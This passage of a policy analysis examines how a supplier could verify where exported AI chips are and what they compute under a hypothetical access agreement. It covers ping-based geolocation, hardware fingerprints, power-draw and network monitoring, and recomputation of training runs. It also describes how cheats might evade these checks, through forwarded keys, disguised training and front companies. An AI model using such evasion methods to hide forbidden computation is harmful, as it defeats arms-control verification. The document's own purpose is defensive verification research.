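Tracking rules protect a recipient from hidden controls but do not stop a supplier from openly cancelling its service. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access to models, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out have. It contrasts the classified threshold in an American executive order of June 2026 with the EU's AI Act, under which the legal basis for officials to demand access to a model is public. It also wants access decisions to be proportionate and limited in time.

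The invented agreement could apply these principles to the supplier, with the review panel from the penalty ladder hearing appeals.

| Reason for stopping access | Notice | What the supplier must provide | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected violation | None | The evidence that the penalty ladder requires | Appeal to the panel, which decides within 90 days |
| Newly discovered danger in a model | None, but the suspension ends after 14 days unless the panel extends it | The flaw and the test results, in confidence | Ask the panel to restore access sooner |
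| Change of policy | Twelve months | A published decision with reasons | Receive all chips and computing time already paid for |

The notice periods differ because the risks differ. A month's notice would be useless against a suspected violator, who could finish a forbidden run within days. But a bank or hospital may need months to replace its AI provider, and a new government's change of mind is rarely an emergency. The American order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so under the 14-day limit the US government would have had to convince the panel before the order ended.

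Companies can make commitments too. RUSI cites Microsoft's pledge to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This gives European customers a powerful ally in the courts of Microsoft's home country, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost, and some customers could not wait for a verdict.

The panel has a similar weakness, because it cannot make a government ship chips. The supplier could deposit money in a neutral bank, which would pay the recipient if the supplier ignored a ruling. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a government that believed its security was at stake. It could compensate a hospital for an interrupted service, but it would be little use to a country that lost access during a war. Governments that rely on AI for their defence will therefore probably still want chips and models that no foreign supplier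 can withdraw.

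## Can outsiders establish where declared chips are?

Any agreement to ship chips on conditions starts with a list of which chips went where. In the invented agreement, the list has 50,000 chips in two buildings, and the supplier needs a way to find out if a few hundred of them leave. American export controls show what can happen when a supplier has little more than sales records.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is nine times the stock in the invented agreement, and about half the number that the US government later approved for legal sale there. The smuggled chips would provide as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

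Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips starting from American indictments and press investigations, which have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes and so give a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then use statistical models to estimate the total. Their results depend on the share of smuggling that stays hidden, which nobody can observe. For example, if the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, the true total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling hidden, but a million with 90 per cent hidden.

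A rough check suggests that the estimate is at least plausible. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is roughly $37,500 a chip. At that price, the $2.5 billion of technology in the Super Micro indictment would be about 67,000 chips, and seven schemes of that size would account for the whole estimate.

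Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate that chip smuggling happens, but Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had smuggled chips to China, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating, and Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. If Nvidia cannot determine whether one large customer smuggled chips, sales records are not enough to establish where chips are.

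### Records, visits and hidden trackers

A chip often changes hands several times before anyone uses it. The designer may sell it to a server manufacturer, which sells it to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Most of this happens outside the United States, where American police have little power to intervene. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

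The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for such schemes using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry and reports from companies that discover their own violations. It also does end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as declared. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, thinks these methods can break up large smuggling rings but will never stop all smuggling.

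Belfield proposes a chip registry as a first step. It would make the records more useful, especially if both buyers and sellers had to report every sale. If a reseller reported selling 1,000 chips and the buyer reported receiving 900, investigators would know which sale to examine. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a central registry alongside technical checks. A registry alone relies on accurate reports, so a chip that was secretly moved would stay listed at its old location until someone checked for it there.

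An inspector can look for missing chips by checking a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 declared chips, or 1 per cent, are missing. If the inspector picks 300 identity numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the theft. If only 50 chips were missing, the same sample would reveal it about a quarter of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips to be equally confident. The inspector should also test the chips electronically, because a thief can move a label to a worthless board.

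The main constraint is a shortage of staff. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes on-site inspections as effective but costly, and proposes reserving them for high-risk exports. The bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar expects that this would still not be enough. The bureau could accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists. It would need the power to withdraw accreditation, because auditors who depend on exporters for work have a reason to overlook violations.

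American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge. A hidden tracker can follow chips through ports and warehouses, where most other methods work badly. But it only helps with shipments that someone already suspects, and an access agreement could hardly rely on it, because a recipient that found secret devices in its deliveries would have good reason to distrust the supplier.

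### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification makes it possible to check every connected chip several times a day without visiting. It uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The verifier sets up servers at known places, called landmarks, and each chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A check goes as follows:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
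2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that key, and the fresh number shows that nobody recorded the reply earlier.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
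5. It multiplies half of that time by the speed of the signal. The chip cannot be farther away than the result.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres out and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, equipment along the way adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 6, and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The verifier can subtract the 4 milliseconds only if it is sure that the chip cannot sign faster.

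All these delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the verifier can send many challenges and rely on the fastest reply. A cheat can delay replies but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose one of the recipient's data centres is in Johor, at the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula, and the verifier has a landmark server nearby. The island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 2,000 kilometres away, and Shenzhen is about 2,600. The table shows how far away the chip could be for different reply times. The limit for light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, matters because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

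| Round trip | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Places within the fibre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Johor, Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Also Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Also Jakarta and southern Thailand |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Also Bangkok, Ho Chi Minh City and the edge of Hainan |

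A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even if the recipient uses the fastest link physically possible. It does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, let alone in the listed building, because the server would also receive a reply within that time if someone had moved the chip to Jakarta.

More landmarks narrow down the chip's location. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of that city, which excludes Jakarta. But no practical number of servers would distinguish Johor from Singapore, because the distance between them adds only a fraction of a millisecond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions a precision of about 50 miles. The signal would have to return in about 0.8 milliseconds to achieve that, so the verifier would need a landmark close to each data centre and a very precise value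 for the signing time.

This is good enough to verify a ban on chips in China, but the verifier also needs inspectors to check a promise to keep chips in two named buildings.

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been moved. If a chip declared at the Johor data centre takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be in Shenzhen, or a broken undersea cable could be sending the traffic by a longer route. The verifier should treat the delay as a reason to ask questions, as with a single alarm in the penalty ladder.

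Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but its signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Measuring how long signals take to travel is also fairly cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the software update might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google, so the verifier might not have to build a network.

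### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

The obvious way to cheat is to leave a computer in Johor that forwards each challenge to the real chip in Shenzhen, but forwarding adds at least 26 milliseconds in fibre, which the server would detect. To avoid that delay, the computer in Johor would have to sign the challenge itself, which requires the chip's secret key.

Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They could then send the chip anywhere while a cheap computer used the key to answer location checks in its place. The paper suggests identifying chips instead by hardware fingerprints, which are harder to copy to another machine than a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences even between chips of the same model, and these can affect how a chip behaves. The verifier would record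 each chip's fingerprint before export and compare it with later measurements.

Their prototype recognised chips that it had measured before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Telling chips apart in a large fleet is much harder. Suppose one pair of chips in 10,000 is too similar to tell apart. A test of 20 chips involves only 190 pairs, so it would probably include no such pair. In a fleet of 50,000, each chip would have about five lookalikes, any of which could be substituted for it. A chip's behaviour may also change with heat and age, which could make it fail the check even if it had not been swapped.

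The fingerprint test must also be fast enough not to mask the delay that would reveal a chip is elsewhere. If measuring a fingerprint takes a second, a cheat could forward the test to Shenzhen and hide the extra 26 milliseconds in that second. Fingerprints are therefore a promising additional safeguard, but they are not ready to replace keys. For now, the verifier could use them during inspections, when timing does not matter because the chip is in front of the inspector.

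### How CSET compared the methods

The most thorough comparison so far comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five categories of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. They required a method's results to be, roughly, possible for an outsider to confirm (verifiable), correct (accurate), hard for a cheat to fake (secure) and possible for the verifier to obtain again (repeatable).

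| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector goes to the site and identifies the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software reports which chips are in the owner's systems | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | A receiver uses satellite signals | No |
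| Geolocation by network topology | The verifier infers the place from the networks the chip connects to | No |
| Geolocation by ping | A server times the chip's signed reply | Yes |

All the methods that failed were too easy to defeat, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar, for example, considers a video walkthrough directed by an auditor a cheaper alternative to a visit, but warns that the owner could stage it or generate the footage with AI. This method will presumably get weaker as AI video improves.

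CSET then compared the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in each one. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

That result is striking, but it depends on assumptions about how many chips smugglers divert and how often they can fool the check, and nobody knows either number. Running millions of scenarios shows that the ranking holds across the assumptions the researchers tried, but not how the methods would perform against a state that had learned to extract keys. CSET acknowledges that pings have serious limitations.

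Pings would also be cheaper than inspections under the invented agreement, assuming an inspection costs $20,000. Visiting both data centres every month would then cost $480,000 a year, while three landmark servers would cost $75,000 at IAPS's price. Even if this one recipient had to pay $1 million for the software update, pings would be cheaper within three years, and they could check every chip daily.

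The two methods also work well together. CSET recommends following up with physical inspections, and Avellar would use pings to find anomalies, then send an inspector or ask for video. This suits the penalty ladder because an inspector can still see the chips when a damaged cable delays every ping from a data centre.

### Chips that do not answer

Chips packed in crates cannot reply to pings, and Avellar notes that pings reveal little during shipping and storage, before anyone installs the chips. The method is therefore weakest in transit, which is when smuggling typically happens, according to Transformer.

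A registry can partly make up for this. If it recorded each chip's shipping date and required a first reply from the declared site within, say, 60 days, a missing reply would expose a diverted shipment. By then the chips might already be running in China, and the supplier would be too late to prevent the loss. But it could still stop the next shipment to the same buyer, which it cannot do when the buyer is a shell company that vanishes before anyone checks.

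Silence is harder to interpret once the chips are running, because chips break and owners switch them off for repairs or to save power. Suppose that on a normal day 1 per cent of the 50,000 chips, or 500, do not respond. If a thief takes 300, the number rises to 800, which an inspector might attribute to a temporary rise in outages. If the owner normally gets nine out of ten silent chips working again within a month, only 50 of the original 500 will still be silent a month later, along with all 300 stolen ones. The inspector can then ask to see those 350 chips. The owner should have to produce broken chips as well, because otherwise stolen chips could be passed off as broken ones that were thrown away.

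In data centres with no internet connection, an inspector could bring the challenge in person and have the chips sign it on the spot. This confirms which chips are present that day but not whether they are still there the following week, so the inspector would have to return unannounced.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip, as Hoefer objects. Senator Tim Scott complained at the December hearing that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's transcript. A Chinese company could rent every chip in the Johor data centre, and the chips could still pass every location check. To detect this, the verifier would need the operator's customer records and some way of checking what the chips were doing. Pings also cannot find a chip that was never on the list.

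### The Chip Security Act

In December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week.

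In June, the bill's House sponsor offered a full version for the defence bill, though negotiators may have changed it since (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). This version keeps the one-year deadline from the March version, so the requirement could start as late as December 2027. It gives the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options first. Besides audits, company statements and pings, the department could accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Destinations of concern are countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and any others the department adds.

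The June text of the bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and the department may set different requirements for different regions and companies. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* nevertheless praises the bill for letting companies choose the method that suits them. The choice matters because the methods are not equally good. Audits and pings correspond to the two methods that passed CSET's test, but a company's statement about its own chips is only as reliable as the company. The text tries to address this by requiring an American company to show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. CSET recommends a simpler approach, in which the department would start by accepting any method that meets all four criteria.

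The June version is weaker than the one the committee approved in March. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required a rule under which companies report to the government when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be. In the June version, the rule "may include" this requirement. If the department left it out, a company could find that it can no longer confirm the location of 300 chips and have no duty under the act to tell anyone. A registry of every exported chip's location and user is also optional. Rehman argues that the department should have to keep one, partly because it would help verify a later treaty.

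The department could also waive the requirements if they overburdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with a sufficient supply of foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Chipmakers who expect tracking to drive away customers would no doubt ask for a waiver, but the conditions would be hard to meet while Nvidia's chips remain far ahead.

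The Congressional Budget Office expects that enforcing the March version of the act would require the equivalent of ten more employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at a cost of $12 million through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The office also expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties. Ten people could write the rules and process reports, but they could not visit data centres around the world. Companies would do most of the work, as under the November rule on remote access.

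The act also offers something to recipients. The original bill, published by Huizenga's office as the *Chip Security Act* (2025), predicted that better security could bring "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. The June version requires the Commerce Department to recommend ways to loosen export controls for countries whose chips have the new mechanisms. It does not require the department to follow its own recommendations, so a country that accepted tracking would still depend on Washington's goodwill. An access agreement could make this a definite promise. For example, the recipient would be entitled to its next delivery if, over two years, every chip in Johor had either responded on time or been found by inspectors where the owner said it was.

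## Can inspectors and instruments establish what chips are used for?

A chip that passes every location check may still be training a forbidden model. Under the hypothetical agreement, the recipient may not train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP without consent, so the verifier has to find out what the chips are used for. Suppose that 25,000 of the recipient's 50,000 H100s are in the data centre in Johor. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they could reach that limit in just under 12 days.

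Inspectors could already count, seal and film what is in such a building, but they would find it much harder to establish what the chips have computed. The methods for that exist mostly as designs and tests on single chips, although researchers made a good deal of progress in 2026.

### The declaration

An inspection would start with a ledger in which the recipient lists, for each job, the chips used, the start and end times, and whether the job trained a model or ran one. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the next check "compute accounting". The verifier confirms that the entries are true, and the recipient then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

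The Johor chips provide 18 million chip-hours a month, and a forbidden run takes about 7 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 15 million of those hours, the other 3 million are too few for a forbidden run that month. After three such months, however, 9 million hours are unexplained, which is enough for a forbidden run. The inspectors therefore have to keep a running total of unexplained hours or confirm a larger share of the hours.

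A ledger can also contain false entries even when its totals add up. A recipient that used 7 million chip-hours on a forbidden run could record them as time spent answering customers' questions, and the rest of the inspection is mostly meant to detect that kind of lie.

### Counting, sealing and filming

Inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the chip registry, which reveals missing or substituted chips. They also map the cables, because thousands of chips can train one model only if they can exchange data quickly. Then they put numbered seals on the racks and cable cabinets, and cameras at the doors and loading bays. If someone moves a server out or connects two separate halls, a broken seal or camera footage shows it at the next visit.

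The later steps depend on this, even though none of it reveals what a chip computed. For example, a monitor on the data centre's network cable is useless if staff can lay a second cable or carry a drive out.

### Power readings

Next, the inspectors clamp a sensor around a chip's power cable. A chip regularly updates a model's weights when training it, but never when using it to answer questions. During each update, the chip mostly waits for its memory, so it briefly draws less current and the sensor records a dip.

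In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether instruments can identify what a chip is being used for, using one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks, and used them to train a program to classify each recording as training, running a model, or other work. The program was right 97 per cent of the time, even for models that were not in its training data.

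Then they disguised the training in four ways. For three of the disguises, a program that had learned only from the others caught at least 99 per cent of the training. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixes brief updates to a small part of the model with long stretches of ordinary question-answering, and the program caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the 12-day run in Johor would have taken between 16 and 38 days.

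Cheats will not limit themselves to disguises that researchers have already tried. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore recorded only permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. On one H200 GPU, the program caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among question-answering, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

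This method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, which has to be made on the recipient's own chips. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed the best-hidden training completely and gave no warning. Inspectors would have to watch while the recipient makes the recording. They should also occasionally run training themselves to test the alarm. This training should resemble what a cheat would hide, because the spoiled program still caught undisguised training almost every time.

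Each test used only one chip. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 68,000 a day across 25,000 chips. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would give inspectors almost 700 alarms a day. They could do better by looking for alarms on thousands of chips at once, since a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) begins to extend detection beyond single chips by modelling the power meter of a whole data centre. Kimpson reports that the method finds training hidden among declared work, but so far only in simulation.

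### How much a power meter can miss

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest hidden computation that a perfect power meter could not rule out. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner can therefore do the declared work with less energy than inspectors assume and use the difference for hidden work.

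They measured these overheads on Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the hidden work as a share of the most the machine could do in the declared format. The table applies their results to Johor, assuming H100s behave similarly.

| What the verifier has | Hidden work it cannot rule out | Time to reach 10^25 operations in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter only, theoretical worst case | 116% | 4 days |
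| Power meter only, against a disguise the researchers tried | At least 41% | 11 days |
| Power meter plus the tightest extra checks, including rerunning the declared work | 5.9% | 78 days |

The worst case exceeds 100 per cent because the hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. Even with the practical disguise, the recipient could finish a forbidden run about as quickly as it could without hiding it, so a power meter alone cannot enforce the limit. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it takes, a cheat needs two and a half months to finish the run, which gives inspectors time for two or three more visits.

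### Network taps

Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. In their example, each group of 128 chips has fast internal connections, but its link to everything else is far too slow for training updates, though fast enough for text. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, it would also block large training runs that the agreement allows, so it suits halls that the recipient has declared for answering questions only.

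*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes monitoring the cables between the data centre and the outside world. A device computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, which changes if the file changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the recipient stores the data. If the verifier later asks for a record, the recipient cannot supply an altered version without being caught.

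The device also rewrites details such as the timing of messages, which a cheat could use as a code. It is meant to stop anyone from getting the results of a forbidden run out of the building unnoticed, but it does not prevent the run itself. A model is worth much less if nobody can take it out of a monitored building, although the recipient could still use it there. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet built one.

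### Sampling the records

Inspectors can't check every job in the ledger, but they can check a random sample of records, just as they sample chips to find missing ones. If 5 per cent of the records are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.95^60). The sample size needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total, so the method is practical even for very large data centres. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only one record in a thousand is false, inspectors need 3,200 samples for a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one.

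In Johor, a single forbidden run would use about 3.2 per cent of a year's chip-hours. If each sample is a random chip-hour, inspectors need about 93 over the year for a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls within the run.

Inspectors can rely on a sample of records only if they can recognise a false one. The records must also cover everything the chips did, because inspectors cannot sample activity that was never recorded.

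### Recomputing a training run

The most detailed proposal for meeting both conditions is by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a well-known language model. It works like this:

1. At random moments, firmware pauses a chip and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, which the owner cannot alter.
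2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The inspectors receive hashes of the transcript.
3. The inspectors choose chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
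5. A computer that both sides trust picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier one, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one.
6. If the results match, the transcript is probably genuine, and the computer can use it to work out how large the run was.

The weights in a chip's memory depend on the exact data and settings used to train them, so an owner would find it very hard to invent a different training history that produces the same weights. Inspectors also need to repeat only a small part of the training. A 90-day run with a checkpoint every hour has 2,160 segments, and rerunning 60 of them takes less than 3 per cent of the original compute. The owner has to store all 2,160 checkpoints, though, and each can take up terabytes.

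Shavit's formula also gives the number of chips to inspect. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit could have come from a legal run, so he aims to catch runs of at least twice the limit. In Johor, the hardest such run to catch would spread its second 10^25 operations over a whole month, because it would then need only about 3,900 chips at top speed, 15 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, 95 per cent of those chips will have at least one from that month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 14.7 per cent chance of containing evidence, and inspecting 15 chips a month gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding some. To catch runs that only just pass the limit, inspectors would have to check roughly twice as many chips.

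Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch 10 million chips worldwide for runs of this size. That staffing is realistic, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But he assumes that chips log their own memory, and hundreds of thousands of chips already on the market in 2023 had no such function. He also found no simple way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate.

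The weakest part of Shavit's proposal is the claim that nobody can forge a transcript. He hopes this is true but does not prove it, and other researchers have fooled earlier versions of the check. An owner could, for example, split a forbidden run into several legal ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would counter this by requiring every run to start from random weights produced by an agreed generator. He would also have owners commit to their training data before they know which moments the chips will record. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know what to prepare for.

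### Recomputing a model's answers

If the recipient logs a forbidden training run as time spent answering questions, inspectors have to recompute answers to check this. The recipient might serve its customers with a compressed model, which takes less computing, and use the hours it saves for training.

Until recently, recomputation, in which a verifier reruns a request and compares the answers, seemed too imprecise to show whether an owner had run the declared model. Chips round numbers at every step, and the order of the additions affects the rounding, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. When the verifier was given the random seed that the owner's software had used to choose its words, more than 98 per cent of the tokens, or word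 fragments, matched. After 300 tokens, about a paragraph of text, the check could distinguish a model compressed to four-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced AI inference results to the last bit, except for a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The verifier has to know the type of chip, the software versions and settings, and how many requests the chip was handling at once. The owner would only need to record one extra number at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier need not own the same chips as the recipient.

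Requiring an exact match makes cheating much harder to hide, because a cheat can no longer blame a discrepancy on rounding. But the experiments covered only running a model. For training, the verifier still has to accept an approximate match, and someone has to decide how large a discrepancy to allow.

### The report

At the end, the inspectors report whether the chips were all present, how many chip-hours remain unexplained, how many samples they recomputed, and which alarms they could not resolve. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that a chip's activity did not resemble the declared work. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip ran undeclared test programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to further questions but does not establish a violation. In the invented agreement, an alarm would lead to a query,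 the lowest step of the penalty ladder.

### What nuclear inspectors do differently

The IAEA has inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades, and much of the procedure above copies its methods. A plant operator declares how much nuclear material it had at the start of a period, how much came in and how much left. Inspectors measure what is there at the end and check whether it matches the declaration. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors aim to detect a loss before a country could turn the material into a bomb, so they check fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month.

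Countries that have accepted the agency's Additional Protocol also allow visits at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already on the site. In return, they may insist on managed access, which lets them cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors to a fixed route, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

Short-notice visits and managed access would work in a data centre, but nuclear-style material accounting would only partly work for chips. If someone takes eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, it stays missing, but a chip that spent two weeks on a forbidden run can go back to its declared work, and a later count will find nothing wrong. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface with a cloth and find traces of uranium years after someone handled it, whereas a computation leaves traces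 only in records that the owner may control. Chip inspectors therefore need an unbroken record of how each chip is used, which is why so many proposals involve logs, hashes and permanent sensors.

Chips are in some ways easier to verify than nuclear material. They can be counted exactly and identified by serial number, while a plant that processes tonnes of plutonium solution always has some measurement error. Inspectors can also check a calculation by repeating it, sometimes with results identical to the last bit, which they can't do with a reactor's operation.

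### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) arranges verification methods in six layers. In principle, each layer could show on its own whether a country is complying, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. The paper considers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
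|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most complete record of what each chip does | One side may not trust the maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | The data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check on the total amount of computing | Needs a separate trusted computer for recomputation |
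| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information that the owner does not control | Other countries can't easily check it |

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. They may also be more effective than they seem, because a large secret run needs many helpers. If 50 people know about it and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, which is doubtful in a country that punishes informers and their families.

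Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when they thought that physical inspections could start immediately but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research. Their most optimistic estimate was that engineers could take less than two years to design and test a secure processor that can be added to existing chips to monitor them. Harack and colleagues expected that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The governments would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides have checked.

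The tests of 2026 bring this closer, but they were mostly laboratory experiments, and none involved an opponent with a state's resources. Researchers now seem to be focusing on equipment that can be installed in existing buildings. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, combines network taps with recomputation for this purpose. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers mostly agree on what a first working version should contain.

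MIRI's draft treaty would badly need these tools. It lets members run existing models but bans large training runs, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart in every monitored data centre. Its article on chip use lists much the same steps as the Johor inspection, including cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning declared work. If governments signed such a treaty before the tools were ready, they could still shut data centres down, which an inspector could easily confirm with a power meter. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a ban on training today would mean such shutdowns, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

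### Customers who rent chips

In the rental tier, the supplier owns the building and can install any instruments. It has to find out who the customer is and what they are doing.

An identity check establishes who owns the customer's company, who pays the bills and who logs in. The provider already keeps usage records because it charges by the hour. The recipient in the rental tier may use up to 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 58 days to reach the training limit. The provider will notice if one customer reserves all of them for two months.

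A careful cheat would split the forbidden run, perhaps evenly among ten front companies that each rent 500 chips for the same 58 days. A provider that adds up usage by owner can catch this if its identity checks reveal who is behind the front companies. It may also notice heavy traffic between customers who claim to be unrelated, because the ten groups of chips have to exchange training updates.

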